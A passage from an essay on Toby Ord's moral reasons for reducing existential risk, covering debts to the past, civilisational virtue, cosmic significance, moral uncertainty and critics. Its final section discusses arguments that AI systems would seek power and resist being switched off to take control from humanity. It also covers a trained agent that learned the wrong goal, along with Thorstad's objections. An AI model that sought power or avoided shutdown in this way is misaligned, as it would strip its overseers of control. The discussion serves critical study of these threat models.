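That seems too quick. A company that dissolved itself to avoid compensating the people it had poisoned would add to the wrong. But the company's victims would outlive it, whereas human extinction would leave no human victims to compensate. Ord's argument therefore works better for damage to animals and ecosystems, which could outlast humanity, though some of them might recover without human help.

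### Humanity as an adolescent

Ord's argument from virtue treats humanity as a single group agent made up of everyone who ever lives. Since humanity is about a fifth of the way through a typical species' lifespan, he compares it to an adolescent who is strong enough to get into serious trouble but not wise enough to avoid it. Humanity puts its whole future at risk for the sake of the short term. Ord reckons that looking eight years ahead, or a couple of election cycles, is like an adolescent thinking about the next eight hours.

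Ord sees several vices in humanity's neglect of existential risk. Humanity is imprudent when it ignores threats to its entire future, and impatient when it strongly favours the present generation over all later ones. If it recognises the danger but still fails to make safety a priority, it also lacks self-discipline.

Sandberg (2025), in *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks*, quotes a passage in which Ord leaves open whether civilisational virtues have "a fundamental moral significance" or are just a useful way of diagnosing weaknesses. Suppose one humanity carefully reduces its risks, while another ignores them and survives by luck. If these virtues matter in themselves, the lucky humanity has a fault even though nothing went wrong, and virtue is a separate reason to reduce risk. If they are only useful for diagnosis, its only mistake was to endanger present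 and future people, which Ord's first two reasons already cover.

In *If Now Isn't the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?*, a review of Ord's book, Kritika Maheshwari doubts that humanity is an agent. She notes that philosophers generally expect a group agent to have some rational procedure for making decisions as a group. A company or a state can have one, but humanity, scattered across continents and centuries, seems to have none. She thinks a better question may be how humanity could become a group agent.

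If Maheshwari is right, it may be a mistake to call humanity imprudent. Humanity may be like a crowd that drifts into a busy road, which has no character of its own even if the people in it are careless.

Sandberg partly defends Ord. He argues that a group can have a virtue that its members lack, as when the scientific community corrects errors that biased individuals would leave in place. The philosophers Ryan and Meghan Byerly propose that a group has a virtue to the extent that it tends to behave in the relevant way, and by that standard humanity can already be more or less prudent. Miranda Fricker sets a stricter standard, under which the members must jointly commit themselves to a good end because it is good, and reliably achieve it. Humanity has sometimes come close to meeting it, for example with the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricted chemicals that damage the ozone layer.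 But Sandberg concludes that humanity does not yet have much autonomy as a group.

Someone who thinks this is not enough for a civilisational virtue can still apply virtues to individuals. Sandberg mentions gratitude to past generations and fairness towards future ones. A health minister who ignores the risk of a pandemic is imprudent whether or not humanity is an agent. Applying virtues to individuals avoids Maheshwari's objection but gives up Ord's idea of judging humanity as a whole.

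Maheshwari also draws on the philosopher James Lenman to question the comparison with a human life. Lenman doubts that history has a goal that it would be tragic to miss, and he sees no clear parallel between a person's early death and the end of a species. Whether humanity is now in its childhood or its old age depends on whether it lasts another million years or ends tomorrow.

Maheshwari suggests Ord could reply that humanity's goal is to fulfil its potential, and that humanity is still very young on a geological timescale, so its extinction tomorrow would be like the death of an infant. But she asks how anyone would know when humanity had fulfilled its potential, and whether extinction would still be bad after that.

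Ord can answer Lenman's point about age without assuming that history has a goal. A child who dies at ten dies young because people usually live much longer. Humanity would also die young if it went extinct now, because most species last longer than it has so far. But this comparison concerns only lifespan, so it doesn't show that humanity would grow wiser with age, as adolescents usually do.

### Whether humanity is alone

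Ord's argument from cosmic significance combines three claims:

- Humanity may be the only moral agent in the universe, meaning the only being that can act on moral reasons.
- Humanity may be the only being that can come to understand the universe.
- Earth may be the only place with life. In that case all life here has special importance, and only people could protect it from natural disasters or carry it to other worlds.

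All three claims depend on our being alone, but in different senses. If other planets have microbes but no other life, the third claim is false, but the other two could still be true.

In "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" (2018), Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Ord argue that we should not be surprised to find no other civilisations, even in a universe with so many stars. Suppose that a civilisation arises around a star only if nine conditions hold, each with a chance of one in ten. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have 100 civilisations on average, and would almost certainly not be empty. But suppose that we don't know the nine chances, and that each is equally likely to be anything from zero to one in five. The average is still 100, but there is about a 21 per cent chance that the galaxy is empty, because a few very low values can make civilisations extremely rare.

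They estimate a 53 to 99.6 per cent chance that we are alone in our galaxy and a 39 to 85 per cent chance that we are alone in the observable universe, using ranges based on current science and accounting for the fact that nobody has detected aliens. These figures concern intelligent life, so they support the first two claims much better than the third.

Being alone in the universe may make us more significant without making us more valuable. Kahane (2013) draws this distinction in *Our Cosmic Insignificance*. Pain is just as bad in an infinite universe as in a tiny one, and the same is true of anything good or bad in itself. But something's significance, or how much attention it deserves, depends on what else exists. An accident that fills several pages of a local newspaper may get only a footnote in a history of the county. On this view, humanity could be immensely significant if the rest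 of the universe contains little of value. A post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's practical ethics blog (2016) describes our disappearance as "no more than a sad footnote" if other civilisations exist, but possibly the end of all value if they don't.

Kahane argues in *Importance, Value, and Causal Impact* that being important on the scale of the universe does not require having effects on that scale. If so, humanity could matter on that scale even though it affects almost nothing beyond Earth.

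Kahane's distinction creates a problem for Ord. If humanity is equally valuable with or without aliens, its extinction destroys the same amount of value in both cases, and whether aliens exist should not affect how much a government spends on vaccines. Being alone makes a practical difference only if another civilisation could otherwise do what humanity does. Another civilisation might understand the universe or protect life across the galaxy after our extinction, but if there is no other, nobody will. The first two claims therefore strengthen Ord's case. The rarity of life strengthens it only if it matters that the universe contains some life, in addition to how much it contains.

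### A painless, voluntary extinction

Ord's reason from the present does not count against everyone freely choosing not to have children. His reasons from the past, virtue and cosmic significance differ on whether that choice would be wrong, and on how long humanity's future must be for each reason to apply.

| Reason | Does it count against a painless, voluntary extinction? | Does it need a long future? |
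|---|---|---|
| Paying forward | Doubtful, as there would be no next generation to neglect | No |
| Keeping faith with the dead | Yes, unless continuing costs the living too much | No, but a longer future raises the stakes |
| Finishing projects | Yes, while worthwhile projects remain | Only long enough to make progress |
| Preserving what exists | Yes | No |
| Repairing past wrongs | Only for wrongs to animals and nature | Only long enough to make amends |
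| Civilisational virtue | Unclear | Yes, for the charge of impatience |
| The only moral agent | Yes, if nobody else can protect what is good | No, but a longer future allows it to do more |
| The only being that can understand the universe | Yes, while there is more to learn | Only long enough to learn more |
| Part of the only life | Not directly, since other species would survive | Yes, if the aim is to save life from the ageing sun |

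It is unclear whether a unanimous decision to give up humanity's future would show a lack of virtue. If the decision followed long and careful discussion, it would not look impatient, and humanity would be acting more like a single agent than it ever has. Ord could still object that giving up a good future shows a lack of hope and perseverance, but this objection assumes the future is worth having.

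If life exists only on Earth, humanity's importance to its survival depends on how far ahead one looks. Plants and animals could flourish for hundreds of millions of years without people. But Ord argues that the brightening sun will eventually make Earth uninhabitable for nearly all of them, and that only humanity, or something that comes after it, could prevent this.

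## Does support from five directions make the conclusion robust?

Ord admits that the five reasons have different implications for how much is at stake, but he thinks that together they give broad support to the view that avoiding existential catastrophe matters enormously. A conclusion is robust if it still holds when the moral view behind it changes, and Ord's could be robust in several ways. Each reason might be strong enough on its own to make existential risk a global priority. Each reader might need to accept only one reason, whichever fits what they already believe. Or someone unsure about all five might still have good reason to act, because at least one is probably right.

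Ord remarks that one convincing argument is enough for a reader, but he does not claim that every reason is strong enough alone. The remark holds only if the reason the reader accepts is a strong one. Someone moved only by the duty to repair past wrongs might agree with Ord and still do very little about pandemics.

### What five uncertain reasons add up to

Suppose that each of the five reasons has a 30 per cent chance of being sound. If they are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.7<sup>5</sup>, or about 17 per cent, so the chance that at least one is sound is about 83 per cent. If either all five are sound or none is, the chance that at least one is sound is 30 per cent.

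The five reasons could also be partly independent. Suppose they all depend on humanity's future being worth having, and that this has a 50 per cent chance of being true. If it is true, each reason has a 60 per cent chance of being sound, independently of the others. Each reason still has a 30 per cent chance overall, but the chance that at least one is sound is now about 49 per cent.

| How the reasons are related | Chance that at least one is sound | Expected total weight, if each sound reason adds 1 |
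|---|---|---|
| Independent | 83% | 1.5 |
| All share one uncertain assumption | 49% | 1.5 |
| Stand or fall together | 30% | 1.5 |

The last column is the same in every row, so whether the reasons are independent makes no difference to someone who multiplies each reason's weight by its probability and adds the results. It matters only to someone who wants to know whether at least one reason is sound. Even a high chance that one is sound does not show that it is strong. For example, we could have a real duty to honour the dead that requires only a day of remembrance.

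Ord's reasons are partly independent. For example, whether the dead have claims on us has little to do with whether there is life on other planets. But several of the reasons are much weaker if humanity's future would be bad on balance.

### Whether moral views converge

Philosophers often divide ethical theories into three traditions. Consequentialists judge acts by their outcomes, deontologists by duties and by limits on how people may treat one another, and virtue ethicists by character. Ord's list seems to cover all three, since the debt to the past sounds deontological and the civilisational virtues sound like virtue ethics.

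Theron Pummer (2020), in *Review of The Precipice*, agrees that a decent range of views support reducing existential risk, but thinks it leaves out some important ones. Ord draws only one narrow consideration from deontology and one from virtue ethics, and neither is typical of its tradition. More standard considerations may even count against his case.

One of these is the doctrine that causing harm is worse than allowing it. Pummer imagines an asteroid that will destroy all life on Earth unless people deflect it. If they do, many people will have good lives, but many others will have lives not worth living. Those who deflected the asteroid would be causally responsible for the bad lives in a way that they would not be for the results of letting it hit. A deontologist might therefore think it wrong to deflect the asteroid, or at least less important than it seems.

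If this objection works, it also counts against ordinary rescues. A surgeon who saves a young woman's life makes it possible for her to have unhappy descendants, but few deontologists would object to the operation for that reason. The asteroid is also an unusual case, because Ord thinks nearly all existential risk comes from human activity. For risks that humans cause, the doctrine favours caution, because a laboratory that releases an engineered virus, for example, causes the deaths that follow.

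The procreation asymmetry is a more serious problem for Ord, because on that view all the bad future lives count against humanity's survival. Pummer points out that someone who holds this view can also reject Ord's other reasons. They can say that beauty, achievement and debts to the dead do not justify creating so much misery, and that a prudent humanity would choose a peaceful end, for example through globally coordinated sterilisation. They can even say that trillions of miserable lives outweigh Ord's reason from the present, the early deaths of billions of people. On this view, the other four reasons fail together.

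The same person would still want to prevent a permanent dystopia. Pummer concludes that there is wider agreement on preventing dystopia than on reducing existential risk as a whole. This affects which risks should take priority, because he thinks dystopia makes up a larger share of the risk from AI than of the risk from other sources.

Ord has two replies to the asymmetry. One is that humanity should survive so that our descendants can travel through the universe and relieve alien suffering. Pummer answers that deontologists would object to creating miserable lives as a means to this end. A moderate deontologist might allow it to prevent far greater suffering, but there is only a chance that such aliens exist and that humans could help them. The reply also fits badly with Ord's argument from cosmic significance, which is strongest if there is no life elsewhere.

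Ord's better reply is that humanity should keep its options open. If it survives and later becomes confident that the asymmetry is correct, it can bring itself to a peaceful end. If it dies out first and that turns out to be a mistake, nobody can correct it. Ord expects later generations to understand the question better than we do, and thinks that finding out whether humanity's future is worth having would be extremely valuable.

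Pummer objects that survival could also lead to an irreversible outcome, because humanity may become trapped in a dystopia that it cannot escape even by dying out. There may also be kinds of misery that no number of wonderful lives can make up for. In that case, a future in which trillions of people flourish in each century and one person suffers terribly could still be extremely bad. Pummer thinks the full calculation might favour survival, but perhaps only narrowly.

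The margin could be narrow. Suppose, for example, that if humanity survives, there is a 90 per cent chance that later generations will be free to choose their future and a 10 per cent chance of an inescapable dystopia. If they are free, there is a 20 per cent chance they will discover that adding good lives has value, and they will then create a future worth 100 units. Otherwise they will end humanity peacefully, at a value of zero. The good future contributes 0.9 × 0.2 × 100 = 18 units of expected value, and the dystopia subtracts a tenth of its disvalue. Leaving aside the people alive now, survival is better than extinction in expectation only if the dystopia is less than 1.8 times as bad as the good future is good.

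The example also assumes that if people concluded humanity should end, they would agree to end it, which seems unlikely. Keeping options open is therefore a good reason to reduce existential risk for someone undecided about the asymmetry, but a weak one for someone who is nearly sure of it and fears dystopia.

### Whether a good cause is a priority

Even if nearly every moral view favours reducing existential risk, some may rank it below other causes. EA Forum's *Ethics of existential risk*, an entry in an online guide for effective altruists, warns that people often overlook this distinction. Existential risk may be much harder to reduce than, say, the suffering of farmed animals. Someone who counts the whole future can still put existential risk first because so much more is at stake. Someone who thinks the two problems matter about equally should probably help the animals.

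Ord's reason from the present supports a large government programme, but a donor who cares only about people alive now may do better to buy bed nets. It is even harder to set priorities using the past, virtue or cosmic significance, because nobody has worked out how to weigh, for example, a debt to past generations against the good that bed nets do.

In the second chapter, Ord argues that neglecting a real duty to protect humanity would be far worse than investing heavily in protection when there was little duty to do so. The unnecessary investment would waste resources that could have gone to other good causes, but people who neglected a real duty would have failed in perhaps their most important one, and nobody could put it right. So long as the duty is plausible, Ord thinks it would be reckless to ignore it.

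This is a good argument for spending more than the world spent when Ord was writing. He estimated that people spent more each year on ice cream than on making sure their technologies did not destroy them. The body that upheld the ban on biological weapons had a yearly budget of $1.4 million, less than the cost of running an average McDonald's. The world could multiply this spending many times without giving up much else.

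The argument is less helpful once spending is high, because wasted money can also do irreversible harm. For example, a child may die of malaria because the money for a bed net went elsewhere. Jim Holt complains in The New York Review of Books that Ord's reasoning sets no limit on sacrifice. Each reduction in risk makes humanity's expected future longer and more valuable, which justifies a further sacrifice to protect it. Ord suggests spending about 1 per cent of gross world product, which would be a limit, but that figure does not follow from his comparison of the two mistakes.

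### What happens when people weigh the views

*Moral uncertainty about population axiology* (Greaves and Ord, 2017) examines a more exact rule for deciding under moral uncertainty, which treats it like uncertainty about facts. A person multiplies the probability of each moral view by how much is at stake if that view is true, then adds up the results. A view that is probably false can still determine the choice if enough is at stake, just as people insure their homes against fires that will probably never happen.

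In one of their examples, humanity can expect to last another million years, with 7 billion people in each century. Everyone alive can give up 0.1 per cent of their lifetime wellbeing to lower the chance of extinction by one in 100,000. The cost is equivalent to 7 million whole lives. The expected benefit is

70 trillion future lives × 1/100,000 = 700 million lives.

Total utilitarianism counts both the benefit and the cost, for a net gain of 693 million lives, while the person-affecting view counts only the cost of 7 million. The gain is 99 times the cost, so total utilitarianism outweighs the person-affecting view for anyone who thinks it at least about 1 per cent as likely to be true.

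Under this rule, total utilitarianism largely determines the decision in cases like this, and Ord's other reasons hardly affect it. But Greaves and Ord use total utilitarianism only to rank outcomes. Someone can accept the ranking and still believe that some ways of bringing about the best outcome are wrong.

The result also depends on how long humanity would otherwise last. If the risk stayed at one in six per century, humanity could expect only about six more centuries, and even total utilitarianism would reject the sacrifice.

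Greaves and Ord show that total utilitarianism prevails over most of its rivals if the affected population is large enough, because each extra person raises the stakes under total utilitarianism but not under those rivals. One exception is a family of views on which an extra life improves the world only if its wellbeing is above a certain level. If that level is high enough, adding billions of mediocre lives makes the world much worse. Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term*, adds that the stakes can also keep rising with population under asymmetric views.

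The island settlement from earlier is worth 70 units to a total utilitarian and minus 20 on the procreation asymmetry. If the whole future has the same mixture of lives, someone undecided between these two views should want that future to happen only if they give total utilitarianism more than a 22 per cent chance of being right. A larger population does not change this threshold, because it multiplies the 70 and the 20 equally.

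People must also decide how to compare the stakes on different views. In the extinction example, Greaves and Ord assume that total utilitarianism and the person-affecting view place the same value on helping someone who already exists. If people instead rescale the views to give each equal influence, total utilitarianism prevails only in some circumstances.

Greaves and Ord accept that the rule can go wrong, since a tiny chance that it is wonderful to set cats on fire should not lead anyone to do it. They think extinction is more like home insurance, because nobody who knows the debate should give total utilitarianism and similar views less than about a 1 per cent chance of being true. But they say it is not unreasonable to reject the rule because of results like theirs.

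This leaves Ord with a trade-off between the strength of his case and the variety of reasons behind it. If people act on the view with the highest stakes, they have a very strong reason to reduce existential risk, but that reason comes almost entirely from the future. Giving the views more equal weight makes the variety of his reasons matter more, but it also makes the vast number of future people matter less.

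### Whether the future does all the work

Some critics think the appeal to many moral traditions hides a utilitarian argument. The intellectual historian Émile Torres criticises longtermism in a short book and in a Current Affairs interview, *Why Effective Altruism and “Longtermism” Are Toxic Ideologies* (2023). In *Response to Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’*, Haydn Belfield says Torres argues in the book that longtermism assumes total utilitarianism, which only a minority of moral philosophers accept. Belfield replies that longtermism does not need this assumption, and credits Ord with showing longtermism's links to conservatism, obligations to the past and virtue ethics.

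Avital Balwit makes a similar point in *Response to recent criticisms of longtermism*, which answers a later essay by Torres. Torres quotes Bostrom as saying that reducing existential risk should be the first four priorities, but leaves out the sentence's opening words, which limit the claim to standard utilitarians.

These replies show that a person can be a longtermist without being a total utilitarian, but not that Ord's other reasons would justify the same priorities. Belfield himself soon returns to the number of future people, arguing that there would be trillions even if humanity never left Earth and lasted only as long as an average mammal species.

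The philosopher Alice Crary says in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023) that longtermists often profess uncertainty about moral theories but still lean towards utilitarianism. She thinks they are wrong to judge wellbeing from a detached standpoint, because this hides the history of particular injustices and the social structures that sustain them. She does not discuss Ord's reasons from the past, virtue or cosmic significance.

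Ord's concern with repairing past wrongs partly answers Crary. But he treats repairing them as a reason for humanity to survive, while she wants people to change the institutions that still cause harm. Her objection to the way longtermists reason would therefore remain even if Ord dropped total utilitarianism.

Holt finds two kinds of reason in Ord's book, happiness and what he calls ideal goods, such as knowledge, beauty and justice. He includes humanity's possible uniqueness but does not discuss the debt to the past or the civilisational virtues. Most of the value he describes lies in the future, so even a reader who rejects utilitarianism may be relying on what later generations will achieve.

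Holt prefers a reason from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler that Ord does not emphasise. If people learned that humanity would die out within a century, much of what they do now, such as looking for a cure for cancer or building fairer institutions, would seem pointless. The value of our own lives therefore depends partly on people living after us. This gives us a reason to protect the next few generations, but Holt thinks the reason weakens for generations further in the future, since few people despair that the universe will end in billions of years.

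The critics are right that the argument from the future makes the largest difference to how high a priority existential risk should be. But if they mean that Ord's case fails without total utilitarianism, they are wrong, because his argument from the present does not depend on it.

### The facts that all five reasons assume

All five reasons assume that existential risk is substantial and that people can reduce it. If there is a 50 per cent chance that both are true, the 83 per cent chance from earlier falls to about 42 per cent, even if Ord's moral reasons are fully independent. More moral reasons could not raise it above 50 per cent.

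There is little direct evidence about events that have never happened, and Pummer suggests that a sufficiently sceptical person might put the total risk this century at one in 1,000 instead of one in six. The case for action also depends on how much people can reduce the risk. Belfield thinks that the right policies, such as strong arms control, might reduce existential risk by 1 to 10 per cent, but gives no calculation for these figures.

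AI accounts for more than half of Ord's total risk estimate, so doubts about AI risk matter most. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) questions one of the main arguments that AI is an existential risk. The argument starts from instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would all find certain things useful, especially power. The conclusion is that advanced AI systems would probably seek enough power to take control from humanity permanently.

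Thorstad replies that an agent can find power useful without being willing to do anything to get it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Those who fear a catastrophe must show that AI systems would lack such scruples.

People who argue that AI is an existential risk often point to systems that learned the wrong goal in training. One learned to collect keys when it was supposed to use them to open chests. Thorstad answers that language models understand what people want much better than these simple systems did. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, and it said no and gave sensible reasons. Its answer is weak evidence, because GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a system that gives the right answer in conversation may not act on it during a long task.

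Thorstad has a better objection to a mathematical argument by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They take any set of rewards an agent might assign to outcomes and consider every way of shuffling those rewards among the outcomes. At least as many of these arrangements favour keeping options open as favour closing them off, and being switched off closes off nearly every option. Thorstad replies that training does not choose a system's values at random from these arrangements. Similarly, there are many more ways to harm an old woman crossing the street than to help her, but this does not make a decent person likely to harm her.

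Thorstad also imagines replacing the "off" state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which a system can enter but never leave. If the network is large enough, the same mathematics favours entering it. Designers could then remove the danger easily, unless the system recognised that the states were much alike. In that case, counting options would not predict what the system does.

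These objections show that some arguments for catastrophe are incomplete, not that the risk from AI is small. Thorstad concludes only that doubts about the risk make work on poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive. Even if the risk from AI were zero, Ord's other estimates would leave an existential risk of about 7 per cent over the century, nearly half of it from engineered pandemics. It is also easier to check whether people can reduce the pandemic risk, because they can test vaccines and protective equipment against ordinary outbreaks.
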